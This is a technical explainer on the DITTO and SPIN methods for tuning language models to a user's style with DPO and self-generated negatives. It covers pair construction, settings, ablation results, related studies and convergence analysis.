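After the warm start, the model writes ten responses to each of the seven prompts at temperature 1.0. Temperature sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before it picks each token, and a value of 1.0 leaves them unchanged. The responses therefore reflect what the model tends to write, including its less likely choices. A lower temperature would make the ten responses more alike.

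Each round adds its samples to a single ranking, with the demonstrations at the top and the samples below them from newest to oldest. Any two responses to the same prompt with different ranks can form a preference pair. An online comparison ranks a demonstration above a sample from the latest round. A replay comparison ranks a demonstration above a sample from an earlier round, and an intermodel comparison ranks a later round's sample above an earlier one's. The term "online" is slightly loose, since by the tenth step of a round the samples come from a model that is nine updates old.

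Online and replay comparisons rely only on the assumption that the user's emails are better than the model's. Intermodel comparisons also require the model to improve from round to round. Shaikh and colleagues don't guarantee this improvement, but they report that their models tended to improve. They add intermodel comparisons because the other two kinds lower the probability of everything the model writes and raise only that of the seven emails, which can cause overfitting. In their tests, removing either the replay or the intermodel comparisons lowered the win rate.

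### Counting the pairs

The first DPO step requires negatives, so sampling has to start at step 0. Sampling every ten steps over a 40-step run gives four rounds, at steps 0, 10, 20 and 30. Each round adds 70 samples, for a total of 280. Each sample forms one pair with the demonstration for its prompt, so there are also 280 pairs of a demonstration and a model sample.

Intermodel pairs are far more numerous. Two rounds provide $10\times 10=100$ pairs per prompt, or 700 across seven prompts. Four rounds can be matched in six ways, which makes 4,200. The pool grows during the run:

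| DPO steps | Samples so far | Online pairs | Replay pairs | Intermodel pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| 11–20 | 140 | 70 | 70 | 700 |
| 21–30 | 210 | 70 | 140 | 2,100 |
| 31–40 | 280 | 70 | 210 | 4,200 |

DITTO fixes the mixture in each batch at 70% online, 20% replay and 10% intermodel comparisons. A batch of about 24 pairs therefore has roughly 17 online, 5 replay and 2 intermodel pairs. If batches were drawn at random from the whole pool, 94% of the pairs in the last round would be intermodel pairs, and the user's emails would hardly appear. With the fixed mixture, the model trains on only about 72 of the 4,200 intermodel pairs over the last 30 steps.

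The first round has no earlier checkpoint to draw on, so its batches can contain only online comparisons. Shaikh and colleagues don't specify whether these comparisons fill the whole batch or leave it at about 17 pairs. Either way, each of the seven emails serves as the preferred response about 125 times during the DPO stage.

The DPO steps are very small, which should limit memorisation. The learning rate, which scales the size of each update, is $10^{-6}$ for DPO and $3\times 10^{-5}$ for SFT. The AdamW optimiser rescales gradients so that each step moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate. All 40 DPO steps together can therefore move a weight by at most about $4\times 10^{-5}$, only slightly more than one SFT step at the full rate. If a reimplementation of DITTO barely changes the model after SFT, the DPO learning rate is worth checking.

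The learning rate also starts low, rises during the first quarter of the DPO stage, and then stays constant. The rise takes ten of the 40 steps, which is exactly the first round, so the model changes least while it has only online comparisons to learn from.

### One email through two rounds

The following texts are invented and exaggerate how much a model would change in ten steps. The prompt asks for an email telling a reading group that Thursday's meeting is now at 3 pm.

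| Writer | Invented response |
|---|---|
| User (demonstration) | Hi all, Thursday is now at 3, same room. Skim section 2 if you can and skip the proofs. Ana |
| Model, round one | Dear all, I hope this email finds you well. I am writing to inform you that Thursday's meeting will now take place at 3 pm. Thank you for your understanding. |
| Model, round two | Hi everyone, just a quick note that Thursday's meeting is now at 3 pm. Please let me know if you have any questions! |

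In round one, the only comparisons are online ones, which pair Ana's email with each of the model's ten attempts. Training on the pair shown here lowers the probability of "I hope this email finds you well" and "I am writing to inform you". "Thursday" appears in both emails, so training raises its probability in one and lowers it in the other. These effects largely cancel, so most of the training signal comes from the differences between the emails.

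After ten steps, the model writes ten new attempts. The one in the table has lost the formal opening but still contains phrases that Ana wouldn't use. The three texts now give three pairs:

| Preferred | Dispreferred | Kind | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's email | Round two | Online | Lowers "just a quick note" and the closing offer to answer questions |
| Ana's email | Round one | Replay | Keeps the formal phrases from coming back |
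| Round two | Round one | Intermodel | Favours the plainer email over the formal one |

The replay pair has less influence if round one already gave it a clear margin, because the DPO weight shrinks as the margin grows. If later training makes the formal phrases more likely again, the margin falls and the pair's weight rises, so training on it pushes the model away from those phrases more strongly.

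The round-two email is preferred in one pair and dispreferred in another. Since a batch contains about 17 online comparisons and only two intermodel ones, training still pushes such emails down overall. The round-one email is dispreferred in both of its pairs, so it should end up with the lowest implicit reward of the three, with the round-two email in between and Ana's at the top. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as smoothing the implicit reward. The model learns that the plainer round-two email is closer to what Ana wants, even though she would write neither.

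The intermodel label can be wrong for any particular pair. One of ten round-two attempts may be stiffer than the best round-one attempt, and the ranking would still rank it higher.

### Settings and running time

Shaikh and colleagues chose the settings by random search on one author from each of their two text collections, using separate validation texts. They kept these settings fixed for all the other authors. The search gave the same values for both collections.

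| Setting | Value | Values in the search |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA rank | 16 | – |
| SFT learning rate | $3\times 10^{-5}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $3\times 10^{-4}$ |
| SFT batch size | 4 | – |
| DPO learning rate | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $3\times 10^{-4}$ |
| DPO batch size | about 24 | – |
| DPO steps | 40 | – |
| DPO coefficient β | 0.05 | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 |
| Samples per demonstration | 10 | 1, 5, 10 |
| Steps between sampling rounds | 10 | 1, 5, 10 |
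| Sampling temperature | 1.0 | – |
| Online / replay / intermodel | 70 / 20 / 10 | also 50 / 25 / 25 and 70 / 10 / 20 |

The LoRA scaling factor, alpha, is 32. Dividing it by the rank gives 2, so LoRA doubles the adapter's contribution to each weight matrix.

These values are a reasonable starting point, but the search gives little reason to think they are the best for a new user. It relied on two authors, and three of the chosen values are at the edge of the range tried: the lowest DPO learning rate, the most samples per demonstration (ten), and the longest interval between rounds (ten steps). A user with only seven emails would have to set aside some of their demonstrations as validation texts to run their own search.

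DITTO took about 15 minutes to train on seven demonstrations, and SFT took about 2. All training ran on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. Shaikh and colleagues call sampling a bottleneck and suggest faster inference software such as vLLM. Sampling could probably be faster, because at 200 tokens per email, 280 samples total only 56,000 tokens. The ten samples for each prompt also don't depend on one another, so a GPU can generate them in parallel.

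### Where the published descriptions differ

The paper uses the symbol $K$ in more than one way. In the pseudocode, it is the number of DPO updates between two sampling rounds. In the main text, the model produces new samples "at most K times during the training process", so $K$ is the maximum number of rounds. The appendix describes $K$ as the frequency of sampling and lists 1, 5 and 10 as the values tried. The settings table doesn't use the symbol but lists a "resample step-rate" of 10.

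The choice matters for anyone rebuilding the method, because ten rounds in 40 steps would mean new samples every four steps, 700 samples instead of 280, and 31,500 possible intermodel pairs. The wording in the settings table favours ten steps between rounds, as does a separate experiment in which Shaikh and colleagues varied the number of iterations from one to four.

A less visible discrepancy is that the pseudocode uses $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the model before SFT, but in the text the reference is the model after SFT, which stays frozen from then on. SFT raised the example email's log-probability from −400 to −200, so if the original chat model were the reference, the email's log-ratio would already be 200 before the first DPO step. If SFT also raised the log-probability of one of the model's attempts by 40, the margin would start at $0.05\times(200-40)=8$. The pair's weight would then be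 $\sigma(-8)\approx 0.0003$ instead of 0.5, so the pair would have almost no effect on DPO training.

The version in the text is therefore much more plausible. It is easy to implement the other version by mistake, because switching off the LoRA adapter restores the model to its state before SFT. Readers can confirm both the reference model and the resampling interval in the code that Shaikh and colleagues released.

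### Replacing DPO with KTO or SimPO

DITTO's way of building comparisons doesn't depend on the DPO loss. KTO and SimPO are two well-known alternatives, but Shaikh and colleagues report no numbers for either, so the argument below is based on the form of the losses.

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), by Ethayarajh and colleagues, uses single responses labeled desirable or undesirable instead of pairs. It still uses a reference model, and it compares each response's log-ratio with a common baseline. The seven emails would be desirable and the 280 samples undesirable, so the emails would need extra weight to offset the 1 to 40 ratio. KTO has no natural equivalent of the intermodel comparisons, because two labels can't express that a sample is worse than the user's email but better than an earlier attempt. Mixing old and new samples among the undesirable responses would still keep the effect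 of replay.

SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), by Meng, Xia and Chen, keeps the pairs, including the intermodel ones, but drops the reference model. It replaces the DPO margin with

$$\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response and $\gamma$ is a lead that the preferred response has to reach. Dividing by length is attractive for emails, because a user's terse note and a model's long one become comparable. It also saves the memory and computation for the reference model.

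SimPO's lack of a reference model is a bigger problem when the negatives are the model's own outputs than with ordinary pairs. After the warm start, the user's 200-token email has an average log-probability of −1.0 per token. If the model's attempt is also 200 tokens long and has a total log-probability of −150, its average is −0.75, so SimPO starts by scoring the model's attempt above the user's email. Without the warm start, the user's average would be −2.0 and the gap would be much larger.

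To reverse the order, the user's exact wording has to become more predictable to the model than its own typical output. Each round adds new samples that are again likely under the model, and the user's emails must lead those by $\gamma$ as well. With seven emails, the easiest way to satisfy this is to memorise them. DPO is less demanding because it only requires the probability of the user's email to rise relative to that of the attempt, compared with their probabilities after the warm start.

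## Which model outputs to use as negatives

In most of DITTO's pairs, the preferred response is one of the user's seven emails, so only the negatives are left to choose. They can come from the current model, from earlier checkpoints or from the model before DPO began, and there can be two per prompt or a hundred. Shaikh and colleagues tested several of these choices on CMCC, a collection of students' emails and blog posts, by changing one part of the method at a time. GPT-4 judged which of two outputs was closer to the author's real writing.

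| Version of DITTO | Win rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.1% | – |
| No intermodel comparisons | 68.1% | −2.0 |
| No replay comparisons | 63.6% | −6.5 |
| All negatives sampled at the start | 57.3% | −12.8 |

In the main experiment on CMCC, DITTO's average win rate had a standard error of 2.3 points across the ten authors. Comparing two versions on the same authors removes some of that noise, but a 2-point difference is still too small to rely on. A 12.8-point difference is much harder to attribute to chance.

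### Fresh samples or samples drawn once

Sampling every negative before the first DPO step is simpler, because the rest is then ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset. But it reduced performance more than any other change in the table except updating the reference model during training. If this version kept ten samples per prompt, it had 70 distinct negatives instead of 280, so less variety may explain part of the drop.

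There is also a theoretical reason to prefer fresh samples. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, work out which policy minimises the DPO loss when data are unlimited. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of the preferred responses and $\pi_l$ that of the negatives, drawn independently for each prompt. The result is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

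At DITTO's $\beta=0.05$, the exponent is 20. Suppose that emails differ only in whether they open with "Quick one", and that 60% of the user's emails and 3% of the reference model's emails do. If all negatives come from the reference model, training fully multiplies the odds of this opening by about $48^{20}$, so the trained model would use it virtually every time.

With fresh negatives, $\pi_l$ changes along with the model, and training only comes to rest at a policy that is optimal against its own samples. Setting $\pi_l$ equal to the trained policy and solving gives

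$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_E(y\mid x)^{1/(1+\beta)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/(1+\beta)}$$

where $\pi_E$ is the user's own distribution. The exponents are about 0.95 and 0.05, and the model would open 55% of its emails with "Quick one". Forty small DPO steps stop well short of the first limit and probably of the second. But the limits show where each choice leads. Old negatives keep rewarding one of the user's habits after the model has picked it up, while with fresh ones the reward disappears once the model shows the habit about as often as the user does.

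Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, produced such an overshoot in a deliberately simple test. They started with a small Llama model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. They trained it with DPO on a fixed set of pairs, each preferring a response with three headings to one with two. The model then wrote 81.1 headings per response, turning nearly every word into a heading. Training with SFT on the three-heading responses instead lowered the average from 5.9 to 4.4. The DPO pairs favored more headings without indicating how many were enough.

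A less obvious property of fresh negatives is that lowering their probability has almost no effect on average. The model produces each response as often as its probability dictates. Pushing down every response in that same proportion changes nothing, because the probabilities still have to sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0$$

From this, Pan and colleagues show that for small $\beta$, DPO with fixed preferred responses and fresh negatives follows nearly the same gradient as

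$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

which is SFT with a penalty for leaving the reference model. They checked this with an 8-billion-parameter model on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a judge model compares answers with those of a baseline, corrected here for length. The model's win rate was 12.7% at first. With about 41,600 prompts, further SFT on the preferred responses raised it to 35.8%, and DPO with fresh negatives raised it to 37.6%. With 4,603 prompts, the results were 18.7% and 19.0%.

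DITTO's online comparisons have the same form, but they differ from SFT because the approximation breaks down as margins grow and DITTO's samples are up to nine steps old. Fresh negatives strengthen the training signal. In the earlier example, the user's email had a log-ratio of 20, and the weight of its pair with an old attempt had fallen to 0.05. A new attempt by the current model has a positive log-ratio on average, because that average is the KL divergence from the reference model. If its log-ratio is 5, the margin is $0.05\times(20-5)=0.75$ and the weight is 0.32. Replacing the old attempt with the new one restores more than half of the initial weight.

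Other work also favours fresh samples. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes in its review of earlier research that DPO gave much stronger results when researchers collected new pairs with the updated model in each round. Pan and colleagues added the model's own samples as negatives to an existing dataset. A 10% share of these samples raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and a 20% share raised it to 39.2%. The gain was only about 2 points when the preferred responses were poor.

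### What replay adds

Fresh samples include only what the model writes now. Once "I hope this email finds you well" has become rare, the latest seventy samples may not contain it, so only older samples can serve as negatives that train the model against using it again.

Old samples also avoid the cancellation described above, because the model's probabilities have changed since it generated them. If the phrase appears in 60% of the round-one attempts and the model now uses it 5% of the time, lowering the probability of those attempts has the net effect of moving the model further from its earlier behavior.

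This explains why a small amount of replay can help even though using only old samples worked badly. DITTO limits replay to 20% of each batch. T-SPIN, a later variant of SPIN, keeps responses from the initial model as fixed negatives throughout training.

### Checkpoint against checkpoint

An intermodel comparison includes none of the user's demonstrations, so it raises the probability of whatever became more common between the earlier checkpoint and the later one. These pairs make the model drop its stock phrases faster if it is already losing them, but they also reinforce any copying of whole sentences from the seven emails.

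Ranking later samples above earlier ones is correct only if the model keeps improving, which did not always happen with DITTO. Shaikh and colleagues found that win rates rose by 31.5% in relative terms between the first iteration and the fourth, but dipped by 3.4% at the second. Going beyond six iterations eventually made the model worse. If one iteration means a sampling round and its ten DPO steps, the model after the second iteration generates the round-three samples, so ranking those above the round-two samples would be wrong on average.

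Such mistakes can do little harm at the published settings, since a batch of 24 has only about two intermodel pairs. Having so few pairs also makes the ablation a weak test of whether the labels are right. Removing them lowered performance by 2 points, which is within the noise. Even a real gain wouldn't show that the labels are right, because the pairs might, for example, limit overfitting to the seven emails even if many of the labels were wrong.

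A better test would reverse the labels and check whether the gain disappears. Geng and colleagues did this with a comparable pair of models. They had Llama 3.1 8B and a weaker 3B Llama model answer 50,000 prompts, then trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. With the labels reversed, it fell to 63.2. SFT on the 8B model's own answers lowered it to 62.7, so the gain did not come from training on those answers alone. The effects are small, though, and the two models started 6 points apart, probably much further than two checkpoints separated by ten small steps.

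Geng and colleagues also prove a result for logistic regression that helps to show when intermodel pairs work. In their setting, a model is a vector of weights, and its quality $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between that vector and the ideal one. Training on pairs moves the student towards a better teacher's vector and away from a worse teacher's. In an intermodel pair, the better teacher is more or less the student itself, so all that remains is a step away from the earlier checkpoint. A short calculation shows that a small step of this kind helps if

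$$\alpha_{\text{earlier}}\;<\;s\,\alpha_{\text{now}}$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity of the two checkpoints. Suppose the current model has a quality of 0.80 and the earlier one 0.75. If their similarity is 0.98, the right side is 0.784 and the step helps. If it is 0.90, the right side is 0.72 and the step makes the student worse, even though the label is correct.

The earlier checkpoint should therefore be a worse version of the same model, with the same faults but more severe. Neighbouring checkpoints of a short LoRA run are probably similar enough. If so, almost the only other requirement for the pairs is that the later checkpoint is better than the earlier one. A language model is far more complicated than logistic regression, so this argument shows only that the approach is plausible.

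### How many samples, and at what temperature

Raising the number of negatives per demonstration from two to ten improved DITTO's win rate by about 21% (relative) and made the results vary less between authors. Beyond ten, performance levelled off while sampling time kept growing.

Simple counting explains much of this. If a stock phrase appears in a fifth of the model's attempts, a set of two attempts misses it 64% of the time, a set of ten 11%, and a set of twenty 1%, so going from ten to twenty adds little. The batches also limit how many negatives training can use, since they hold about 170 online comparisons in the ten steps between sampling rounds. Two attempts per prompt give 14 fresh negatives, and each appears about 12 times. With ten attempts per prompt, each appears two or three times, and with more than 24, some would never appear as fresh negatives.

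There is less evidence on temperature, because Shaikh and colleagues did not vary it in their search. The cancellation argument gives some idea of what values other than 1.0 would do. Suppose that at 1.0 the model opens 70% of its emails with "Dear all", 20% with "Hi all" and 10% with "Hello". At 0.5, those shares become 91%, 7% and 2%. "Dear all" is then 21 percentage points too common among the negatives, so training lowers its probability and raises that of the other two, whereas at 1.0 these effects would cancel.

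Sampling the negatives at a lower temperature thus makes training reduce the probability of the model's most common phrases more directly. But part of that probability goes to the model's other habits, which the user may like no better. Ten samples at a low temperature are also nearly ten copies of one email, so they have little of the variety that made ten samples better than two.

### Easy and hard negatives

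A negative is easy if a surface cue, such as length or a stock phrase, distinguishes it from the demonstration, and hard if it is nearly as good as the demonstration. Suppose the user's emails all have about 40 words and the model's attempts all have 150. The model can then learn to rank every demonstration above its own attempts just by favoring shorter emails. Once the margins are wide, the pairs have little weight in training, so they teach the model little about tone or word choice. Training can also exaggerate such a cue far beyond anything in the data, as the test with bold headings showed.

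Hard negatives avoid this problem, but their labels are less reliable, and become even less so as training improves the model. In the earlier example of careful and rushed emails, 12.5% of the pairs had the wrong label. If training improves the model's poor attempts from 3 to 5, every attempt is better than every rushed email (worth 4), and 25% of the labels are wrong.

In theory, the best negatives are very hard, meaning close to the user's own writing. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) proves that if the preferred responces come from the reference model, exactly one distribution of negatives leads DPO to a given target. Pan and colleagues' formula extends this to a user's demonstrations. For DPO to end at the user's distribution, the negatives should follow $\pi_E^{1-\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}$, which at $\beta=0.05$ is almost the user's own distribution. The remaining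 difference would be enough to learn from with unlimited data, but with seven emails it would be indistinguishable from noise.

Experiments with larger datasets show how much the choice of negatives matters. Pan and colleagues sorted five responses per prompt by a reward model's score and trained on different combinations of them. The last two columns give AlpacaEval win rates after training on prompts from two public datasets.

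| Preferred | Negative | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% | 19.3% |
| Best | High | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% | 15.2% |

Changing the preferred response changed the result by up to 10.7 points, compared with at most 2.9 for changing the negative. Geng and colleagues give more importance to the quality gap between the two responses. They trained an 8B model on responses from 21 pairings of Qwen models of different sizes, always preferring the larger model's response, and had GPT-4o rate response quality from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average rating gap up to about 0.55, then levelled off. Improving the preferred response also helped little once it was as good as what the trained model could already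 write.

The two studies disagree about the preferred response, but in DITTO the user's demonstrations already settle that question. The studies largely agree that there must be a clear gap between the preferred response and the negative, and that widening it further helps little. Both results are hard to reconcile with the 12.8 points that DITTO lost when it sampled negatives only at the start of training. The number of prompts may explain the difference. With thousands of prompts, the model keeps seeing new preferred responses, but DITTO uses each of its seven emails about 125 times, so any new information has to come from the negatives.

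Geng and colleagues' results also suggest that some wrong labels do little harm. Their rule labels the larger model's response as better, and GPT-4o agreed in 80.5% of the pairs. Relabelling the data with GPT-4o's preferences gave an average score of 62.9, against 63.4 with the simple rule, so the roughly one in five labels that GPT-4o disputed did no visible harm. However, those labels were spread over a very large set of prompts, whereas one careless demonstration in a set of seven affects a seventh of DITTO's comparisons with the user's demonstrations.

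### Choosing negatives by a reward model's score

DITTO uses every sample without checking its quality. With a reward model, one can generate many responses and choose a negative of the desired difficulty. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 responses per prompt and picked seven by score: the highest, the lowest, and those at the mean and at one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings.

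The best negative was usually the response that scored two standard deviations below the mean. Pairing it with a response two standard deviations above the mean gave a Llama model a win rate of 48.18% on AlpacaEval. When the negative was only one standard deviation below the preferred response, the win rate was 34.63%, and the training loss for similarly close pairs hardly fell. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest gave the lowest training loss but worse results, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as a sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 responses may well be obviously broken, which would make it a very easy negative.

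They also tried a substitute that takes less compute, using the worst of five random samples as the negative. When the preferred response was chosen from 400 samples, this gave a win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% when the negative was the worst of all 400. If scores follow a normal distribution, the worst of five is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so hitting the exact target seems less important than avoiding the extremes.

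Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) applied this recipe to seven European languages in *CROCO*. Their models, with 3 and 9 billion parameters, generated 64 responses to each prompt. They used the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and the response whose score was nearest to two standard deviations below the mean as the negative. On open-ended prompts, the tuned 9B model won 54% to 58% of comparisons with its original version, depending on the language, and the 3B model won 56% to 66%. A second judge gave less favourable results, with the tuned 3B model slightly behind the original in Danish and English.

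CroCo's conclusions about fresh and on-policy data are stronger than its evidence supports. Zhang and colleagues report that training the 9B model on the 3B model's responses worked much worse than training it on its own. But when the model was trained on all languages together, the average gain over the seven languages was 0.4 points with its own responses and 0.2 with the 3B model's. This test also replaced both the preferred and the rejected response in each pair, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the negatives. In a separate test on Danish, generating new pairs during training gave no improvement over a fixed dataset. Zhang and colleagues suspect the model learned to exploit the reward model's errors. DITTO has no external reward model to exploit, so this result is weak evidence about its fresh samples.

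A general reward model is also poor at judging whether text matches one person's voice. For the participant who replaced a tidy email about *Inception* with a rambling one about *Tenet*, tidy emails should be negatives. A reward model would probably score them highly, so CroCo's rule would rarely select them as negatives and might even make them the preferred responses. Random samples are more useful here because they include polished writing as often as the model produces it.

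DITTO could still borrow one idea from this line of work, which is to choose negatives that differ from one another. *AMPO* (2025) selects several negatives at once, favoring responses with low scores but also including different kinds of response. To get this variety, it uses embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's content, and needs no reward model. If several of the ten attempts at an email are nearly identical, one could keep a single copy and sample replacements for the rest. The batches would be more varied, but the negatives would no longer match how often the model writes each kind of email.

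## Large demonstration sets and the fading contrast

DITTO stops after 40 small steps, while the model's emails are still easy to tell from the user's. SPIN starts with a model that has already had SFT on tens of thousands of demonstrations, then trains it on the same demonstrations for about a day and a half on eight GPUs. After that much training, the model's samples may resemble the demonstrations so closely that the model can no longer learn what to change from the pairs.

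### A game between two versions of one model

Chen and colleagues describe SPIN as a game of self-play, like the self-play used to train programs such as AlphaGo Zero. The opponent is the model from the end of the previous round, $\pi_t$, which writes a response to every prompt in the demonstration set. The main player is the model in training, which must distinguish those responses from the demonstrations. When the round ends, the main player becomes the next opponent.

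To tell the two apart, the main player needs a score $f(x,y)$ that is high for demonstrations and low for the opponent's responses. Maximising the average difference between the scores has no finite solution, because the opponent's scores can always fall further. SPIN therefore uses the logistic loss, which flattens out once the difference is large:

$$\min_f\;-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E,\;y'\sim\pi_t}\Big[\log\sigma\big(f(x,y)-f(x,y')\big)\Big]$$

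Here $\pi_E$ is the distribution that the demonstrations come from. The next opponent should then write responses that score well without moving too far from $\pi_t$. This is the KL-penalised objective of RLHF again, with $f$ as the reward and $\pi_t$ as the reference model, so the exact solution is already known. If $f$ has the form $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_t)$, that solution is $\pi_\theta$ itself. Restricting $f$ to this form lets one optimisation update both players:

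$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

This is the DPO loss, with $\pi_t$ as both the reference model and the source of the negatives. SPIN replaces the reference every round, whereas DITTO keeps the post-SFT model throughout. At the start of each SPIN round, all log-ratios therefore return to zero and every pair's weight returns to 0.5. SPIN's KL penalty also applies only to distance from the previous round's model, so nothing in the loss keeps the model near where it was before the first round.

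### Where a round of training leads

Two theorems describe what SPIN converges to. The first is that if $\pi_t$ already matches the demonstrations' distribution, it minimises the loss, so training should leave it unchanged. If it doesn't match, another policy has a lower loss for some value of $\beta$.

The second theorem gives the result of a round that trains all the way to the minimum, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model:

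$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Chen and colleagues read this as confirmation that SPIN converges, since each round raises the probability of responses that the model writes too rarely and lowers that of responses it writes too often. The direction is right, but the size of the step matters too. Let $d_t(y)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)-\log\pi_E(y\mid x)$ be the model's error on a response. Taking logarithms gives

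$$d_{t+1}(y)=\Big(1-\frac{1}{\beta}\Big)\,d_t(y)+c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every response to the prompt. At $\beta=1$, the error disappears after one round. At $\beta=5$, it shrinks by a fifth each round. At $\beta=0.1$, the value in most of SPIN's main experiment, the factor is −9, so the error changes sign and becomes nine times as large.

Suppose a company has 50,000 emails written by its staff, 60% of which open with "Quick one", and the model uses this opening 3% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, a first round trained to the minimum of the loss would make the model use the opening almost always, and a second such round would make it use the opening almost never. Repeated rounds trained to the minimum converge only if $\beta$ is above 0.5. SPIN at $\beta=0.1$ therefore depends on stopping each round well before the minimum, which its small learning rate and two passes over the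 data presumably ensure. Chen and colleagues note that a larger coefficient makes training more stable near the end.

### The 2024 result

The main experiment used 50,000 prompts from UltraChat200k, a collection of chat dialogues. OpenAI models wrote the responses that served as the "human" side of the game. The starting model was a version of Mistral 7B already trained with SFT on the full collection. The scores below are averages over the six benchmarks of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard.

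| Model | Average | Gain | Peak learning rate | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 58.14 | – | – | – |
| Round 1 | 60.80 | 2.66 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 |
| Round 2 | 62.12 | 1.32 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 |
| Round 3 | 62.97 | 0.85 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 |
| Round 4 | 63.16 | 0.19 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.0 |

Another pass of SFT over the collection lowered the average to 57.23. DPO on about 62,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4 reached an average of 61.31, and SPIN exceeded that in its second round without any labels. More than three quarters of SPIN's net gain came from two of the six benchmarks, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Scores on two others, MMLU and Winogrande, fell slightly.

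The gains shrink every round, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the model had reached a limit. But they also reduced the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised $\beta$ fiftyfold for the last one. A pair reaches a margin of 3 at a log-ratio gap of 30 when $\beta=0.1$, but at a gap of only 0.6 when $\beta=5$, so the pairs in round four lost most of their weight after a very small change in the model. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the gains shrank because the signal faded or because these settings made the steps smaller.

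New samples clearly helped, though. When Chen and colleagues trained for more passes on the first round's samples, the scores levelled off below those of round two.

In one example, the model learned a demonstration's distinctive opening but not its restraint. The prompt asks how the economic growth of Horsham, an English town, compares with that of nearby towns. The demonstration opens with a disclaimer about having no access to the latest data and suggests official sources. After SFT, the model claimed that Horsham was growing significantly faster. By round three, it opened with the disclaimer but then quoted growth forecasts of 2.3% and 2.8% from a supposed PwC report.

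### Why the signal fades

At the start of a round, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_t$, and every pair has a weight of one half. The gradient of the loss is then

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}}=-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_t}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big]\Big)$$

The second average is zero, because the negatives come from the very model whose gradient it is. What remains is

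$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}}=\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

The first step of every round therefore points, on average, in the same direction as an SFT step. If $\pi_t$ matches $\pi_E$, the first average is zero for the same reason as the second, so the whole gradient is zero.

In the company email example, each pair combines a random staff email with a random model email for the same prompt. The opening matters only if exactly one of the two has it.

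| Model's use of "Quick one" | Only the staff email has it | Only the model's email has it | Difference | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 58.2% | 1.2% | 57 points | 0.34 |
| 30% | 42% | 12% | 30 points | 0.60 |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 10 points | 0.68 |
| 60% | 24% | 24% | 0 | 0.69 |

Pairs in the second column push the model towards the opening, and pairs in the third push it away. When the model has reached 60%, nearly half of the pairs still differ in their opening, but their effects cancel out. The last column comes from a lemma by Chen and colleagues that the lowest possible loss is $\log 2$ minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sources, a measure of how different they are. The possible improvement falls from 0.35 to 0.01 by the time the model reaches 50%, so most of it is gone well before the two distributions match.

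This fading differs from the fading in DITTO's pairs, where a wide margin reduces a pair's weight. Replacing the reference model resets the margins, but it can't restore a difference between samples and demonstrations that no longer exists.

More SFT lowered the benchmark average while SPIN raised it, even though their gradients agree at the start of a round. The gradients differ after that because the model changes while its negatives stay the same. The negatives' contribution no longer cancels out, so training pushes the model away from its earlier self. SFT's target is the demonstrations' distribution, whereas the target of a SPIN round at $\beta=0.1$ lies far past it. Much of SPIN's advantage may therefore come from exaggerating the difference between the demonstrations and the old model.

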